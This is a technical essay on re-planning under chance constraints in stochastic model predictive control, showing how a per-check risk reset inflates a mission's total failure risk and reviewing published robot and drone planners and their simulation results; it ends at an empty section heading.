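# Re-verifying an agent's plan after each new observation without resetting its risk budget

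## Plans, risk limits and re-planning

An agent that plans under uncertainty, such as a robot or a spacecraft, usually plans, acts for a while, observes what happened and plans again. Where failure would be serious, its operators also set a risk limit, the largest probability of failure they will accept, and the agent may act on a new plan only after a check has confirmed that the plan's risk is within the limit. A plan here is a rule, or policy, that fixes what the agent will do in each situation it may meet until the end of its mission. A certificate is the proof or statistical guarantee that the plan's risk is within the limit. By the second check, the agent has already run some risk and learned something about the world, so it is not obvious which limit the new plan should have to meet.

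A delivery robot has a mission of 100 steps, and its operators accept a 1% chance that it fails at some point along the way. Its original plan carries a 0.4% risk in the first 50 steps. At step 50 the robot reaches a corridor and sees whether it is quiet or busy, which are equally likely. The rest of the original plan carries a 0.2% risk if the corridor is quiet and a 1.0% risk if it is busy. Before the robot sets out, the risk of the whole plan is just under 1%, so the plan passes.

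At step 50, the robot has good reason to replan, either to drive faster through an empty corridor or to look for a way around a crowded one. Either change requires a new check. The simplest check compares the new plan's risk with the original 1% limit, as if the robot had taken no risk so far. This resets the risk budget, so the robot's total risk can exceed 1% even if every check is correct.

### The planning loop

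Model predictive control (MPC), which engineers use for everything from chemical plants to vehicles, is based on repeated planning. Mesbah (2016), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, explains that the controller measures the current state at each sampling time, computes the best sequence of actions over a finite period ahead, applies only the first action, and plans again at the next measurement. The alternative is to work out in advance the best response to every state the system might reach, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, give a related reason to re-plan. In practice a planner can search only a restricted family of plans, so its first plan is rarely the best one, and solving the problem again from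 the latest state recovers some of what it missed.

The planning horizon determines how far ahead each new plan extends. A receding horizon has a fixed length and moves forward with the agent. If it is 20 steps long, a robot at step 50 plans up to step 70, and at step 51 it plans up to step 71. A shrinking horizon always extends to the end of the mission, so in a 100-step mission the robot plans 50 steps ahead at step 50 and ten steps ahead at step 90. This matters for risk because a check can cover only the steps in the plan. In the same mission, a 20-step check at step 50 leaves out the last 30 steps. A shrinking horizon avoids this gap, but it requires a mission with a known end, and the early computations are large. Some designs combine the two. *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) uses a receding horizon for most of the task and offers a shrinking one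 as an option near the end.

### Limits per step and limits per mission

*Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (Ono and Williams, 2008) describes an underwater vehicle that maps the seafloor for up to 20 hours without supervision. Swimming closer to the bottom gives a sharper map but increases the danger that a current pushes the vehicle into the ground. Ono and Williams point out that the operator wants a mission-wide limit, which caps the probability of at least one failure anywhere in the mission, rather than a stagewise limit, which caps the probability of failure at each time step separately.

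People tend to state their requirements for an autonomous vehicle in terms of the whole mission. In an example from *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014), the user asks to go from one place to another within 30 minutes, with less than a 0.001% probability of failure. *Verifiable Mission Planning For Space Operations* (2025) likewise looks for spacecraft plans that meet a safety specification over a finite number of steps with at least a chosen probability.

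A stagewise limit of 1% leaves the probability of completing a mission safely largely undetermined. Suppose a robot is in an unsafe state with probability exactly 1% at each of its 100 steps. The violations could all fall in the same 1% of missions, leaving the other 99% safe throughout, or they could fall in a different 1% at each step, so that every mission fails somewhere. Both cases satisfy the stagewise limit. Wang and Gros object to stagewise limits because they do not account for how violations at different times are related. However, stagewise limits are much easier to compute, since the probability that one state is safe is simpler than the probability that a whole trajectory is. They also suit tasks that can continue after a violation, such as heating a room that may be a little cold for an hour.

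The usual bridge between the two is the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality. For any two events A and B,

Pr(A or B) ≤ Pr(A) + Pr(B),

and the same holds for any number of events. The chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate chances. This is true whether or not the failures depend on one another, because adding the separate chances can only count some outcomes twice. A planner can therefore split a mission-wide limit into shares, one per step, and enforce each share separately. If the shares sum to 1%, the mission's risk is at most 1%.

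For the robot, equal shares come to a 0.01% risk per step. A formula in Wang and Gros gives the same figure in terms of safety. To reach a mission-wide safety level S over N steps, each step needs a safety level of at least (N − 1)/N + S/N, which is 99.99% for N = 100 and S = 99%. The required level approaches 100% as missions get longer. Because the bound counts overlapping failures more than once, the resulting plan is usually more cautious than the operators asked for. Dividing the risk unequally can avoid part of the loss in performance. Ono and Williams compare the planner to a racing driver, who leaves a thin safety margin at the corner, where a little risk saves a lot of time, and a wide one on the straight, where it saves almost none. Their algorithm starts from equal shares, then moves unused risk to the steps where the risk limit constrains the vehicle.

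### Having an acceptable plan at every step

Re-planning also needs recursive feasibility, the property that if an acceptable plan exists now, one will exist at every later re-planning step. *Closed-loop analysis of linear stochastic MPC with risk-averse constraints* (2026) defines it in nearly those terms, starting from a solution at the initial condition. Köhler, Geuss and Zeilinger (2023), in *On stochastic MPC formulations with closed-loop guarantees*, put it first among the properties they want from a controller, since without it the controller may reach a point where its own rules permit no action.

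The standard way to prove that an agent will never run out of acceptable plans is to take the plan from the previous step, remove the action just carried out, and add one safe action at the end of the window. With a shrinking horizon, no action needs to be added. The proof holds if the resulting plan always passes the new check. When disturbances have a known maximum size, a designer can leave enough margin to ensure that it does.

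Probability limits make this harder. Suppose the check at step 50 admits only plans whose remaining risk is 0.6% or less. The rest of the robot's original plan passes if the corridor is quiet, with a risk of 0.2%, but fails if it is busy, with a risk of 1.0%. It fails even though the original plan allowed for a busy corridor and included that case in its overall risk. If no detour brings the risk down to 0.6%, the robot has no acceptable plan. Köhler and colleagues trace the problem to the limits themselves, because a formulation that permits some violations also permits the agent to reach states from which the planning problem has no solution.

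### Conditional risk and its average

The 0.2% and the 1.0% are values of the robot's conditional risk, the probability of failure from here on, given everything it has observed so far. *Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path* (2023), which treats behaviour planning for autonomous vehicles, calls this quantity "execution risk" and derives a rule that links one step to the next:

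risk from here = risk now + (1 − risk now) × average risk from the next state.

The agent either fails now, or survives and faces whatever the next state holds. The first half of the robot's mission can stand in for "now". The average risk after it is the mean of 0.2% and 1.0%, or 0.6%, and the whole mission comes to

0.4% + 99.6% × 0.6% ≈ 0.998%.

The union bound would have given 0.4% + 0.6% = 1.0%, so at risks this small it loses almost nothing here.

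Of 100,000 robots that set out, 400 fail in the first half of the mission. Of the 99,600 that reach the corridor, half find it quiet, and about 100 of those fail later. The other 49,800 find it busy, and 498 of them fail. In total, about 998 robots fail.

A single robot's conditional risk changes considerably during the mission. It starts at 0.998% and drops to 0.6% by step 50, just before the robot looks into the corridor, because the robot has survived the dangers of the first half. The risk then falls to 0.2% if the corridor is not busy or rises to 1.0% if it is, which is about as much risk as the robot faced at the start, even though half the mission is over.

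Under a fixed plan, the conditional risk averaged over everything the agent might observe equals the original risk, provided that failures already suffered count as 1. For the robot at step 50, 0.4% of missions have a risk of 1, 49.8% have a risk of 0.2% and 49.8% have a risk of 1.0%, which again averages 0.998%. The average over the surviving robots alone is 0.6%. It is 0.4 percentage points lower because it leaves out the 400 robots that have already failed, so it does not show that the plan's overall risk has fallen.

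Wang and Gros prove the general result in terms of safety. If a plan meets its mission-wide limit at the start, the probability of completing the rest of the mission safely still meets that limit on average at every later step, counting missions that have already failed as zero. They note that in a particular mission, bad luck can bring the agent to a state where this probability is well below the required level.

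The underlying fact is much older than its use in control. It is called the law of total expectation in probability theory, and a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value is called a martingale. The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* applies the law to beliefs. The probability one expects to hold after seeing the evidence must equal the probability one holds now, so any chance that the evidence will lower it must be balanced by a chance that the evidence will raise it. If the robot's operators were sure that a look into the corridor would lower their estimate of the risk, their present estimate would already be too high.

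All of this depends on the plan staying fixed. If the robot can change its plan after looking into the corridor, it can lower the average risk by detouring around a crowd or raise it by driving faster when the corridor is empty. Probability theory doesn't require the robot to do the former to offset the latter.

### From worst cases to probabilities

According to Mesbah, early work on uncertainty in model predictive control assumed that disturbances lay in a bounded set, without assigning them probabilities, and required plans to satisfy the constraints for every disturbance in that set. The range of possible trajectories could grow so wide over the horizon that the plans became extremely cautious, or no plan could satisfy the constraints. Later methods paired a nominal path with a feedback rule that keeps pulling the system back towards it, so that the real trajectory stays inside a "tube"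 around the path.

Tubes of this kind still require a limit on the size of the disturbance, and the Gaussian, the most common model of noise, has no such limit. Mayne (2015) explains in *Robust and Stochastic MPC* that a controller facing unbounded disturbances cannot satisfy state constraints with certainty, so the designer has to soften them. The designer can require that the constraints hold on average or that they hold with at least a set probability. The second option is called a chance constraint, and the risk limits here derive from it. Ono and colleagues give a practical reason for using chance constraints. There is usually some small chance of a gust strong enough to push an aircraft out of its safe region, so its passengers have to accept some risk and will want to say how much.

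When designers moved to probabilities, they lost the easy argument for recursive feasibility, and they disagree about what re-checking a plan should guarantee instead. There are four main views.

1. Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene (2025), in *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires*, certify each new plan from the state that the agent has actually measured, on the grounds that an assurance against punctures is no use to a driver who already has one.
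2. Hewing, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback*, keep the guarantee as it stood at the start, with all probabilities judged from the initial state, and use later measurements only to improve performance.
3. Wang and Gros carry forward only the risk that remains, by tying the limit on each new plan to what the previous plan would still achieve from the current state.
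4. Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas (2024), in *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees*, use past prediction errors to issue one statistical certificate in advance that covers every later check at once.

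## How a fresh limit at every step adds up

The damage from a single reset has a simple formula. Suppose that a share q of missions fails before a re-check, and that every surviving agent may then adopt any plan whose risk is at most d, the original limit. In the worst case, the survivors use the whole allowance. A share q has already failed and a further (1 − q)d fails afterwards, so

total risk = q + (1 − q)d.

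The operators agreed to d. Subtracting it leaves an excess of

q + (1 − q)d − d = q(1 − d).

When d is small, this excess is almost all the risk the agent had run before the re-check. With a 1% limit, the excess is 99% of q.

For the delivery robot, q is 0.4%, so a reset at step 50 allows a total risk of 0.4% + 99.6% × 1%, or about 1.40%. Of 100,000 robots, 400 fail in the first half and up to 996 in the second, while the operators accepted 1,000 failures in all. The extra failures come from robots that find the corridor quiet. The rest of their original plan carried a 0.2% risk, and the reset lets them drive fast enough to raise that risk to 1%, which adds about 400 failures. Robots that find the corridor busy add none, because the rest of their original plan already carried a 1.0% risk.

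The formula also covers repeated resets if q stands for every failure before the last reset. How fast q grows then depends on how much of the allowance the agent uses between re-checks.

### Three ways to use the same 1%

If an agent re-plans before every step of a mission and each new plan is allowed a 1% risk of failure, the chance of failure over the whole mission depends heavily on where in the plan the risk falls.

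| How each new plan uses its 1% | Risk of the next action | Failure within 100 steps | Failure within 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it on the next action | 1% | 63% | 99% |
| Evenly over a receding window of 10 steps | 0.1% | 9.5% | 39% |
| Evenly over all the steps left in the mission | 1% divided by the number of steps left | 5% | 7% |

In the first row, the agent survives each step with probability 0.99, so it survives 100 steps with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. Multiplying is correct even if the dangers at different steps are related, because the 1% is the risk at each step given that the agent has survived so far.

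With the 10-step window, each action's risk is a tenth of the limit, and the chance of failure over the whole mission is 1 − 0.999^100. When that chance is small, it is roughly the limit multiplied by the number of windows in the mission.

A shrinking horizon does much better, though it still breaks the limit. With 100 steps left, the next action carries a hundredth of 1%. With 99 left it carries a ninety-ninth, and the last action carries the full 1%. The risks add up to

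1% × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) ≈ 5.2%,

and the exact probability of failure is slightly lower, at 5.1%. This sum grows very slowly, so doubling the length of the mission adds only about 0.7 percentage points. Most of the risk comes late. The first 50 steps contribute about 0.7 points to the sum and the last ten about 2.9, because by then the agent has a full 1% to use on a handful of actions.

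### Why the certificates are all true

An agent that uses its whole 1% risk limit on the next action at every step has a 63% chance of failing within 100 steps, even though every certificate it receives is correct. Each certificate covers a complete plan, made up of one action with a 1% risk followed by actions with no risk. An agent that followed any one of these plans to the end would fail with probability 1%. Instead, this agent carries out only the first action, then replaces the safe remainder with a new plan that also starts with a risky action. Over 100 steps, its actual policy consists of the first actions of 100 different plans, and no certificate covers that policy.

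*Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang et al., 2021) gives a two-step version. A racetrack has two sharp curves. Taking the first at 100 mph carries a 10% chance of crashing, as does taking the second at 90 mph. Both are safe at 70 mph. The planner chooses the fastest plan that keeps the crash risk within 10%. It first plans to take the first curve at 100 mph and the second at 70, which uses the whole limit. If the car gets through the first curve, the planner replans with a fresh 10% limit and takes the second at 90. The total risk is 10% + 90% × 10%, or 19%.

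Huang and colleagues show that reducing the limit in proportion to a shorter planning window doesn't keep the summed risk within the mission-wide limit either. Suppose a mission has 100 steps, a 1% risk limit and a 10-step window. The window covers a tenth of the mission, so the planner allows each new plan a tenth of the mission's risk, or 0.1%. If each plan spread that risk evenly, each step would carry 0.01% and the total would be 1%. But the planner can put the whole 0.1% on the next action every time, and the risks then add up to 10%. In general, the summed risk can be as high as the mission-wide limit multiplied by the number of steps in the window.

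A well-designed planner can do this too. An optimiser places risk where it gains the most, and the first curve offers the larger gain in speed. Once the car has passed it, the planner can use the reset allowance only on the second curve. A limit on the whole window is attractive mainly because it lets the planner divide risk unevenly within the window, but that freedom is also why resetting the limit adds so much risk.

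A reset can be hard to spot in published descriptions. Wang and Gros (2022) point out in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* that researchers use "joint chance constraint" for a limit on several requirements at one time step, on the whole mission, or on the prediction window alone. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses it for the prediction window. In *Stochastic Neural Signed Swept Volume for Real-time Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), a robot among moving obstacles likewise re-plans over a short receding horizon with a chance constraint. If each new window gets the same limit, there is no limit on risk over the whole mission. For language-model agents, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* that a separate limit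 on each step cannot track the risk accumulated over a workflow.

### What happens in tests

The figures in the table are upper limits on what a resetting agent may do, and real planners often stay far below them. Huang and colleagues simulated a vehicle at a T-junction where another vehicle was turning left, with a 1% limit on collisions. A planner that re-planned every second with a fresh limit collided in 0.1% of 1,000 trials. A planner that made one plan and never revised it collided in 0.7%. The resetting planner was cautious because it predicted the future as if it would receive no more observations. The junction also contained only one risky event, so the test could not show risk building up over a mission. Another resetting planner, which assumed that future observations would turn out in the most likely way, collided in 1.5% of trials, but its optimistic predictions alone may explain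 that.

A drone planner from 2026 appears to contain a reset in its re-planning formula. Fowler, Er and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-SPECT*, plan tours for a drone that a ground vehicle carries and recharges between flights. A mission fails if a flight outlasts the drone's energy, and the user sets a limit p on the probability that this happens on any tour. When the drone re-plans its next few tours, the required probability of completing them all is

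(1 − p) / (probability of completing all the tours after those).

This leaves room for the tours still to come but doesn't count the risk from tours already flown. Fowler and colleagues state that the mission-wide bound holds whenever re-planning occurs, but it covers only the risk from that moment on. Measured from the start of the mission, the total risk for a drone with a 10% limit that had already run a 4% risk could reach 4% + 96% × 10%, or 13.6%.

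The simulated drones stayed far below that. With a 10% limit and 250 runs for each of four mission sizes, the re-planning drones failed once in 1,000 runs. Without re-planning, average failure rates ranged from about 0.6% to 2.0%. The original plans used only a small part of their allowed risk, and re-planning let a drone end a tour early when it was running late. A reset raises the amount of risk an agent may take, but an agent that re-plans mainly to avoid trouble can still be safer than one that never re-plans.

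### When a reset does no harm

If q is zero, the excess q(1 − d) is zero too. Suppose a message about the corridor arrives while the robot is still on its charger. The robot has run no risk yet, so it can re-plan against the full 1% limit whether the corridor is quiet or busy. The risk over all missions is the average of the risks in the two cases, so if each is at most 1%, the average is too. The same holds for any number of possible messages, however likely each one is. The operators could re-check the plan 20 times before the robot leaves without adding to the total risk, as long as each check is accurate.

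Looking into the corridor at step 50 is just as harmless in itself, since it only gives the robot information. The excess comes from the 0.4% risk that the robot ran on the way there. For the same reason, a reset adds little risk in a mission with one serious danger. If the robot has run almost no risk before that danger, q is still close to zero at the last re-check that matters.

Holding every case to the limit can be stricter than the operators intended. A plan with a 0.4% risk in a quiet corridor and a 1.6% risk in a busy one has an average risk of 1% if both are equally likely, so it passes before the message arrives. If the message reports a busy corridor, the same plan fails.

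### A limit strict enough for every step

The most direct fix is a stagewise limit strict enough for the whole mission. For the robot's 100 steps, this means 99.99% safety at each step, by the formula in Wang and Gros. Resets are then no longer dangerous, because a new plan can't move risk from later steps to the next one. The next action can carry at most a 0.01% risk, however safe the rest of the plan is, so the risk over 100 actions adds up to no more than 1%.

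*Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) applies the same principle in a receding-horizon planner. The planner solves a new problem at each step but always divides the risk among the time steps in the same fixed way, and the combined risk of the states the system actually passes through stays within the total limit. The proof assumes that every one of these problems has a solution, which is harder to satisfy when the limits are tight.

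The limits tighten further as the mission gets longer or the number of dangers grows. Over 10,000 steps, 99% mission-wide safety requires 99.9999% safety at each step. Wang and Gros warn that on long missions the probability limits effectively turn back into hard constraints. *CC-VPSTO* (2024) shows that a planner using the union bound with m obstacles and H time steps would have to divide its limit by mH. With five obstacles and 100 steps, a 1% limit becomes 0.002% for each obstacle at each step.

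### Counting the same failure many times

Much of this strictness is wasted, because the union bound doesn't account for the correlation between failures at successive steps. If a robot gets stuck against a shelf at step 40 and stays there through step 100, one mission has failed, but summing over the steps counts that failure 61 times.

Suppose a plan fails in 1% of missions, the first failure is equally likely at any of the 100 steps, and a robot that fails stays in the unsafe state. Each failed mission then spends about 50 steps in violation on average, so the summed risk is about 50%, although the true risk is 1%. A stagewise limit has the same flaw, because the robots in violation at the last step include all those that failed earlier. If the plan must keep the share of robots in violation at that step below 0.01%, its risk for the whole mission must also be below 0.01%, a hundredth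 of what the operators accepted.

Checking the plan at more points in time makes the overestimate worse. Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, consider a robot with Gaussian noise following a fixed path. The probability of collision at every point is at least some small ε, so the sum over k points is at least kε. As the points get closer together, this sum grows without limit, whatever the true risk is. Some planners instead treat the collisions as independent and multiply the chances of avoiding each one, but their estimate climbs towards 100%. With either method, every path fails the check if the points are close enough together. In examples with a true risk of about 1%, both estimates were wrong by hundreds of percent even with few points.

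Frey, Steiner and How (2020), in *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling*, measured how much summing the risks over the time steps overestimates the collision risk of a simulated car. They planned 50 trajectories through random obstacles and estimated the true risk of each by running 1,000 simulations. The true risk averaged 3.2%. The summed risk had a median error of 1,162%, so the typical estimate was more than 12 times the true risk. In a separate set of 100 riskier trajectories, the true risk averaged 26% and the summed risk averaged more than 300%. All these errors were on the safe side, because they overstated the risk.

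The planner can avoid this waste by counting only first failures. A mission can fail for the first time only once, so the probabilities of a first failure at each step add up exactly to the mission's risk. These probabilities are hard to calculate because they depend on where the surviving robots are likely to be at each step, and removing the failures gives that distribution an awkward shape. Frey and colleagues approximate them by counting only runs that are safe at the start of a short interval and become unsafe during it. This reduced the median error on the 50 trajectories to 41%, but the estimate sometimes fell below the simulated risk. It was above the simulated risk, or within 5% of it, in 86% of cases. *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2021) keeps the guarantee of never underestimating the risk by working with the joint distribution of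 the whole trajectory. Its upper bounds are considerably tighter than the union bound, and its lower bounds show how much the upper bounds could still overestimate the risk.

Overestimating risk by several hundred percent doesn't always make a plan much worse. Janson and colleagues note that the tails of a Gaussian fall off quickly, so a robot can reduce its risk many times over by staying slightly farther from an obstacle. Under Gaussian noise, cutting the chance of hitting a wall at a given step from 1% to 0.01% requires a safety margin about 60% wider. That may lengthen the route only slightly in an open hall, but in a narrow corridor it can leave the robot with no route, even if one exists that meets the 1% limit for the whole mission.

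## First view: certify again from the state now observed

Suppose one delivery robot in 100,000 finds a shelf collapsed across its route at step 50, and the rest of its original plan would then fail half the time. This case adds only 0.0005 percentage points to the risk calculated at the start of the mission, so the plan stays just under its 1% limit. The plan's certificate remains true when the robot meets the shelf, even if the robot drives straight on. But the 50% risk is what matters for deciding what this robot should do next.

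On the first view, every check has to start from the state the agent has just measured. Fiacchini and colleagues hold that a probability calculated earlier becomes meaningless once a new measurement arrives. They compare this to a puncture: once the tyre is flat, the driver has to fix it, however unlikely a puncture was beforehand.

Fiacchini and colleagues criticize a common way of handling states from which no plan meets the limits. In such a state, many controllers ignore the measurement and plan from the state they had predicted for this moment, or from a point between the predicted state and the real one. A plan from that fictitious starting point does meet the limits, so the controller always has something to do. The controller in *Stochastic Data-driven Predictive Control of Linear Systems with Sub-Gaussian Disturbances* (2026) still works this way, and its guarantee refers to the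 last measured state from which the problem had a solution. Fiacchini and colleagues find this inconsistent because the same controllers need a solution from the true state at the first step. A state that would have stopped the mission from starting can thus count as acceptable if the agent drifts into it later.

This is a strong argument for measuring risk from the present state, but it doesn't establish which limit should apply to that risk. For example, a driver who has fixed a tyre might still have good reason to drive more carefully for the rest of the trip.

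### Widening the constraints

An agent that plans from the measured state again risks having no acceptable plan. When disturbances are unbounded, Fiacchini and colleagues think the constraints must in general be loosened, and they look for the smallest loosening that makes the problem solvable. Deori, Garatti and Prandini (2016), in *A relaxation technique to ensure feasibility in stochastic control*, had already proposed a relaxation that applies only when the original problem has no solution.

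Fiacchini and colleagues' scheme applies to systems with linear dynamics. At each step the planner measures the state and splits every predicted state into a nominal part and an error. The nominal part is the path the system would follow from the measured state if no more disturbances occurred. The error starts at zero and is the combined effect of the disturbances still to come. As in the tube methods, a feedback rule keeps the error bounded.

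The planner then needs a region that contains the error with the chosen probability at each future step. These regions are ellipses (or ellipsoids, if the state has more than two dimensions) that all have the same shape. The radius ℓ steps ahead is

ρ(1 − λ^ℓ),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when feedback damps disturbances more slowly. The size ρ depends on the allowed probability of violation, ε. For a state with n dimensions, ρ² = n/ε is large enough for any noise with the assumed variances and correlations. If the noise is Gaussian, a smaller region will do. With two dimensions and ε = 10%, ρ is 4.47 in the general case and 2.15 in the Gaussian one.

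If the safe region is an ellipse of the same shape with radius r, the planner keeps the nominal path far enough inside it to leave room for the error. When that is impossible, it multiplies r by a widening factor γ, which is never less than 1. The nominal state must then stay within a distance of

γr − ρ(1 − λ^ℓ)

from the centre. In the example that Fiacchini and colleagues simulate, r is 12.10 and λ is 0.75. Without widening, the nominal state may be up to 11.57 from the centre one step ahead, but only 10.08 ten steps ahead, because the error has had longer to build up. A heavy penalty on γ − 1 discourages the planner from widening the region more than it must.

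Fiacchini and colleagues prove that, on average, the factor needed at the next step is no larger than the present one. Under further conditions on the costs and the noise, they conclude that the need for widening vanishes in expectation as the system returns to a region where γ = 1 is enough. With Gaussian noise this can't be exactly true of the factor itself, whose average must stay slightly above 1 because it never falls below 1 and a large disturbance can always push it higher. The average state does return to the region, and in an example like theirs, where the noise is small compared with the safe region, the factor's average excess over 1 is negligible.

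The widened certificate guarantees less than the operators asked for. With a factor of 1.2 and ε = 10%, the system has at least a 90% chance at each step of being inside a region 20% larger than the one they specified. That may be fine for a room temperature, but if the constraint represents a wall, the system could hit it while still inside the larger region. Fiacchini and colleagues also describe an alternative that suits walls better, in which the planner keeps the original region and reports the higher probability of leaving it. Their method guarantees that probability only while the nominal path stays inside the region.

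### What the simulations found

Fiacchini and colleagues tested the scheme on a standard benchmark that behaves like a cart pushed along a straight track. Position and velocity each had to stay between −40 and 40, and the push between −10 and 10, with an allowed violation probability of 10% per step. In the hardest test, the cart started at position −40 with velocity 40. A standard controller had no solution from that state, so it couldn't start.

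The new scheme could start, but it had to break a constraint, and which one depended on how strictly it limited the first push of each plan. Each version ran 1,000 times for ten steps, and lower costs are better.

| Limit on the first push | Mean cost | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,999 | Push too strong at the first step in every run, state inside the safe ellipse at all ten steps |
| Soft (the planner may widen it) | 11,552 | State outside the safe ellipse for the first two steps in every run |
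| Hard | 15,460 | State outside the safe ellipse for the first four steps in every run |

The initial forecasts were mostly close to what happened, but they were badly wrong for the hard limit. The forecast probability of being inside the ellipse was 99% for step 3 and about 100% for step 4, yet none of the 1,000 runs was inside at either step. The first plan had applied the hard limit only to its first push and relied on stronger pushes later. Each re-planning step then applied the limit to the next push as well, so the controller could never have carried out the plan behind the forecast. Fiacchini and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees no longer hold for this version.

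They also compared the scheme with the standard controller from two states where both had a solution. From rest at position −30, the mean costs were almost identical, at 2,951 for the new scheme and 2,956 for the standard one. From position −40 with velocity 37, close to the edge, the new scheme's mean cost was 23% lower, at 8,584 compared with 11,085. The cost includes only the cart's distance from its target state and the effort of pushing it. Fiacchini and colleagues give no violation rates for this comparison, so it shows that using the measured state improves performance near the edge, but not that it makes the cart safer.

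### Worst cases for all but one disturbance

If disturbances have a known maximum size, a planner can start from the measured state every time and never has to widen anything. Köhler and colleagues describe robust-stochastic MPC, which treats only one disturbance in each prediction as random and assumes the worst case for all the others.

Suppose a robot has to keep clear of a wall, and a 3 cm margin absorbs one new disturbance with the required probability. A disturbance from one step earlier can still displace the robot by up to 4 cm, and one from two steps earlier by up to 2 cm, because feedback has had more time to correct it. The planner leaves a margin of 3 cm one step ahead, 3 + 4 = 7 cm two steps ahead and 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 cm three steps ahead.

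After the robot has moved, the point that was two steps ahead is one step ahead. The old plan left 7 cm there and the latest disturbance took away at most 4 cm, so at least 3 cm remain, which is what the new check requires. The point that was three steps ahead had 9 cm, lost at most 2 cm and still has the 7 cm it needs. The rest of the old plan therefore passes the new check whatever the disturbance was, and a separate condition on the end of the window covers the step that the planner adds there. The robot always has an acceptable plan, and at every step the probability limit holds given its actual state one step before.

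Certifying again from the observed state makes the planner cautious, because most of the margin several steps ahead comes from worst cases, however much risk the operators accept. Köhler and colleagues simulated a system in which disturbances reach the constrained quantity only after several steps, so the probability-based part of the margin was close to zero. The constraint allowed violations 30% of the time, but the measured rate over 1,000 runs of 300 steps was 0.00%. The planner also did 20% worse on the control objective than a simple linear controller that stayed within the limit, with violations 27% of the time. In a second test with a 10% limit, the measured rate was 0.005%. Noise with a high maximum that it almost never reaches also makes the planner overly cautious, because the plan has to leave room for that maximum.

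*Distributionally Robust Stochastic MPC under Disturbance-Affine Feedback Policies* (2026) likewise adds constraints that must hold for every possible disturbance over the first steps of the plan, and describes recursive feasibility as generally unattainable when disturbances are unbounded. *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Time-Varying Linear Systems* (2024), however, derives sufficient conditions for recursive feasibility even with unbounded disturbances. The earlier results it reviews all relaxed either the starting state or the safety constraints. Where the new conditions hold, the planner doesn't need the widening that Fiacchini and colleagues regard as unavoidable in general.

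### Two planners that check again at each decision

Two planners from 2026 reassess risk as they go, in settings where a failure can end the mission. Both papers that introduce them use the term "risk budget", but the agent does not use up the budget in either algorithm.

Suganda and Hu (2026), in *Adaptive Risk-Certified Event-Triggered Replanning for Dynamic Navigation*, steer a mobile robot among moving obstacles. Their planner, CERT-Replan, keeps its current plan until a risk score gets too high. To compute the score, it first looks at how wrong its recent forecasts of the obstacles were and sizes its safety margins to cover about 90% of such errors. For each obstacle and each step in the planning window, it then samples possible outcomes and measures how far the robot intrudes into the margin. It averages the worst 5% to 30% of these intrusions, divides the result by the depth that counts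 as serious and caps it at 1. The sum over all obstacles and steps is the score R, and Suganda and Hu prove that

Pr(a serious violation within the window, given what is known now) ≤ R.

The proof uses Markov's inequality, which bounds the chance of a serious intrusion by the average depth divided by the depth that counts as serious. The average of the worst outcomes is at least as large as the overall average, so substituting it for the overall average keeps the bound valid. The union bound then adds up the bounds for each obstacle and step.

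When R exceeds the budget, the planner considers alternatives such as slowing down, shifting sideways or passing behind an obstacle. Of those that fit the budget, it picks the one that best meets its planning objective. If none fits, it picks the least risky. The algorithm takes the budget as an input at every step and has no rule that reduces it for risk already taken. In the main simulations, the window lasts 0.6 seconds, while a run can last 60. Suganda and Hu state that the certificate is conditional on present information and covers one candidate plan, not the robot's behaviour over repeated re-planning.

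This re-planning still made the simulated robot safer. In a corridor where the forecasts got worse along the way, the robot collided in 2 of 100 runs, compared with 12 when it used the same safety filter without re-planning. It collided in 9 when it re-planned about as often but at regular intervals, so the timing seems to have mattered. The score R is harder to interpret. In a sensitivity test with a 12-step window, its mean was between 35 and 39. A probability can't exceed 1, so a bound that high certified nothing about the probability of a violation, though R could still serve as an alarm and as a way to rank plans.

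In *Distinguish or Homogenize*, Guo and Wang (2026) study agents that must recover from a fault before their resources run out. In their opening example, a rescue robot is 200 metres underground with 14% of its battery left, and its sensors can't tell a methane leak from smoke. It can use 6% to test the gas or to force open ventilation doors, which would make one exit route acceptable in either case, but it can't do both and still get out.

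The planner keeps a list of the faults that the evidence hasn't ruled out. At each decision, it searches several actions ahead and estimates how likely each plan is to fail under each listed fault. It rejects any plan whose failure probability exceeds a limit δ under any of these faults, then chooses the remaining plan with the best worst-case chance of success. If no plan remains, it uses a fallback plan already certified for all the listed faults or, if there isn't one, the least risky plan it can find.

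The planner tracks the agent's reserves, such as battery charge, as they shrink, but it applies the same risk limit δ at every decision without deducting the risk already taken. Even so, with δ at 10%, the overall failure rate under the worst fault stayed within 10% in all four test settings. Without the certified fallback, it rose to between 36% and 63%. Renewing the full limit at each decision may have done no visible harm because much of the danger lies in the final recovery attempt, so the agent has taken little risk before the last check that matters.

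Guo and Wang also argue for this view. They criticise a rival planner because its risk constraints are set at the initial state and don't adapt when the agent's own actions change which plans are acceptable. But in the one setting where that planner was the strongest competitor within the risk limit, their planner scored only 0.0067 higher on their measure of success.

### How often, or whether at all

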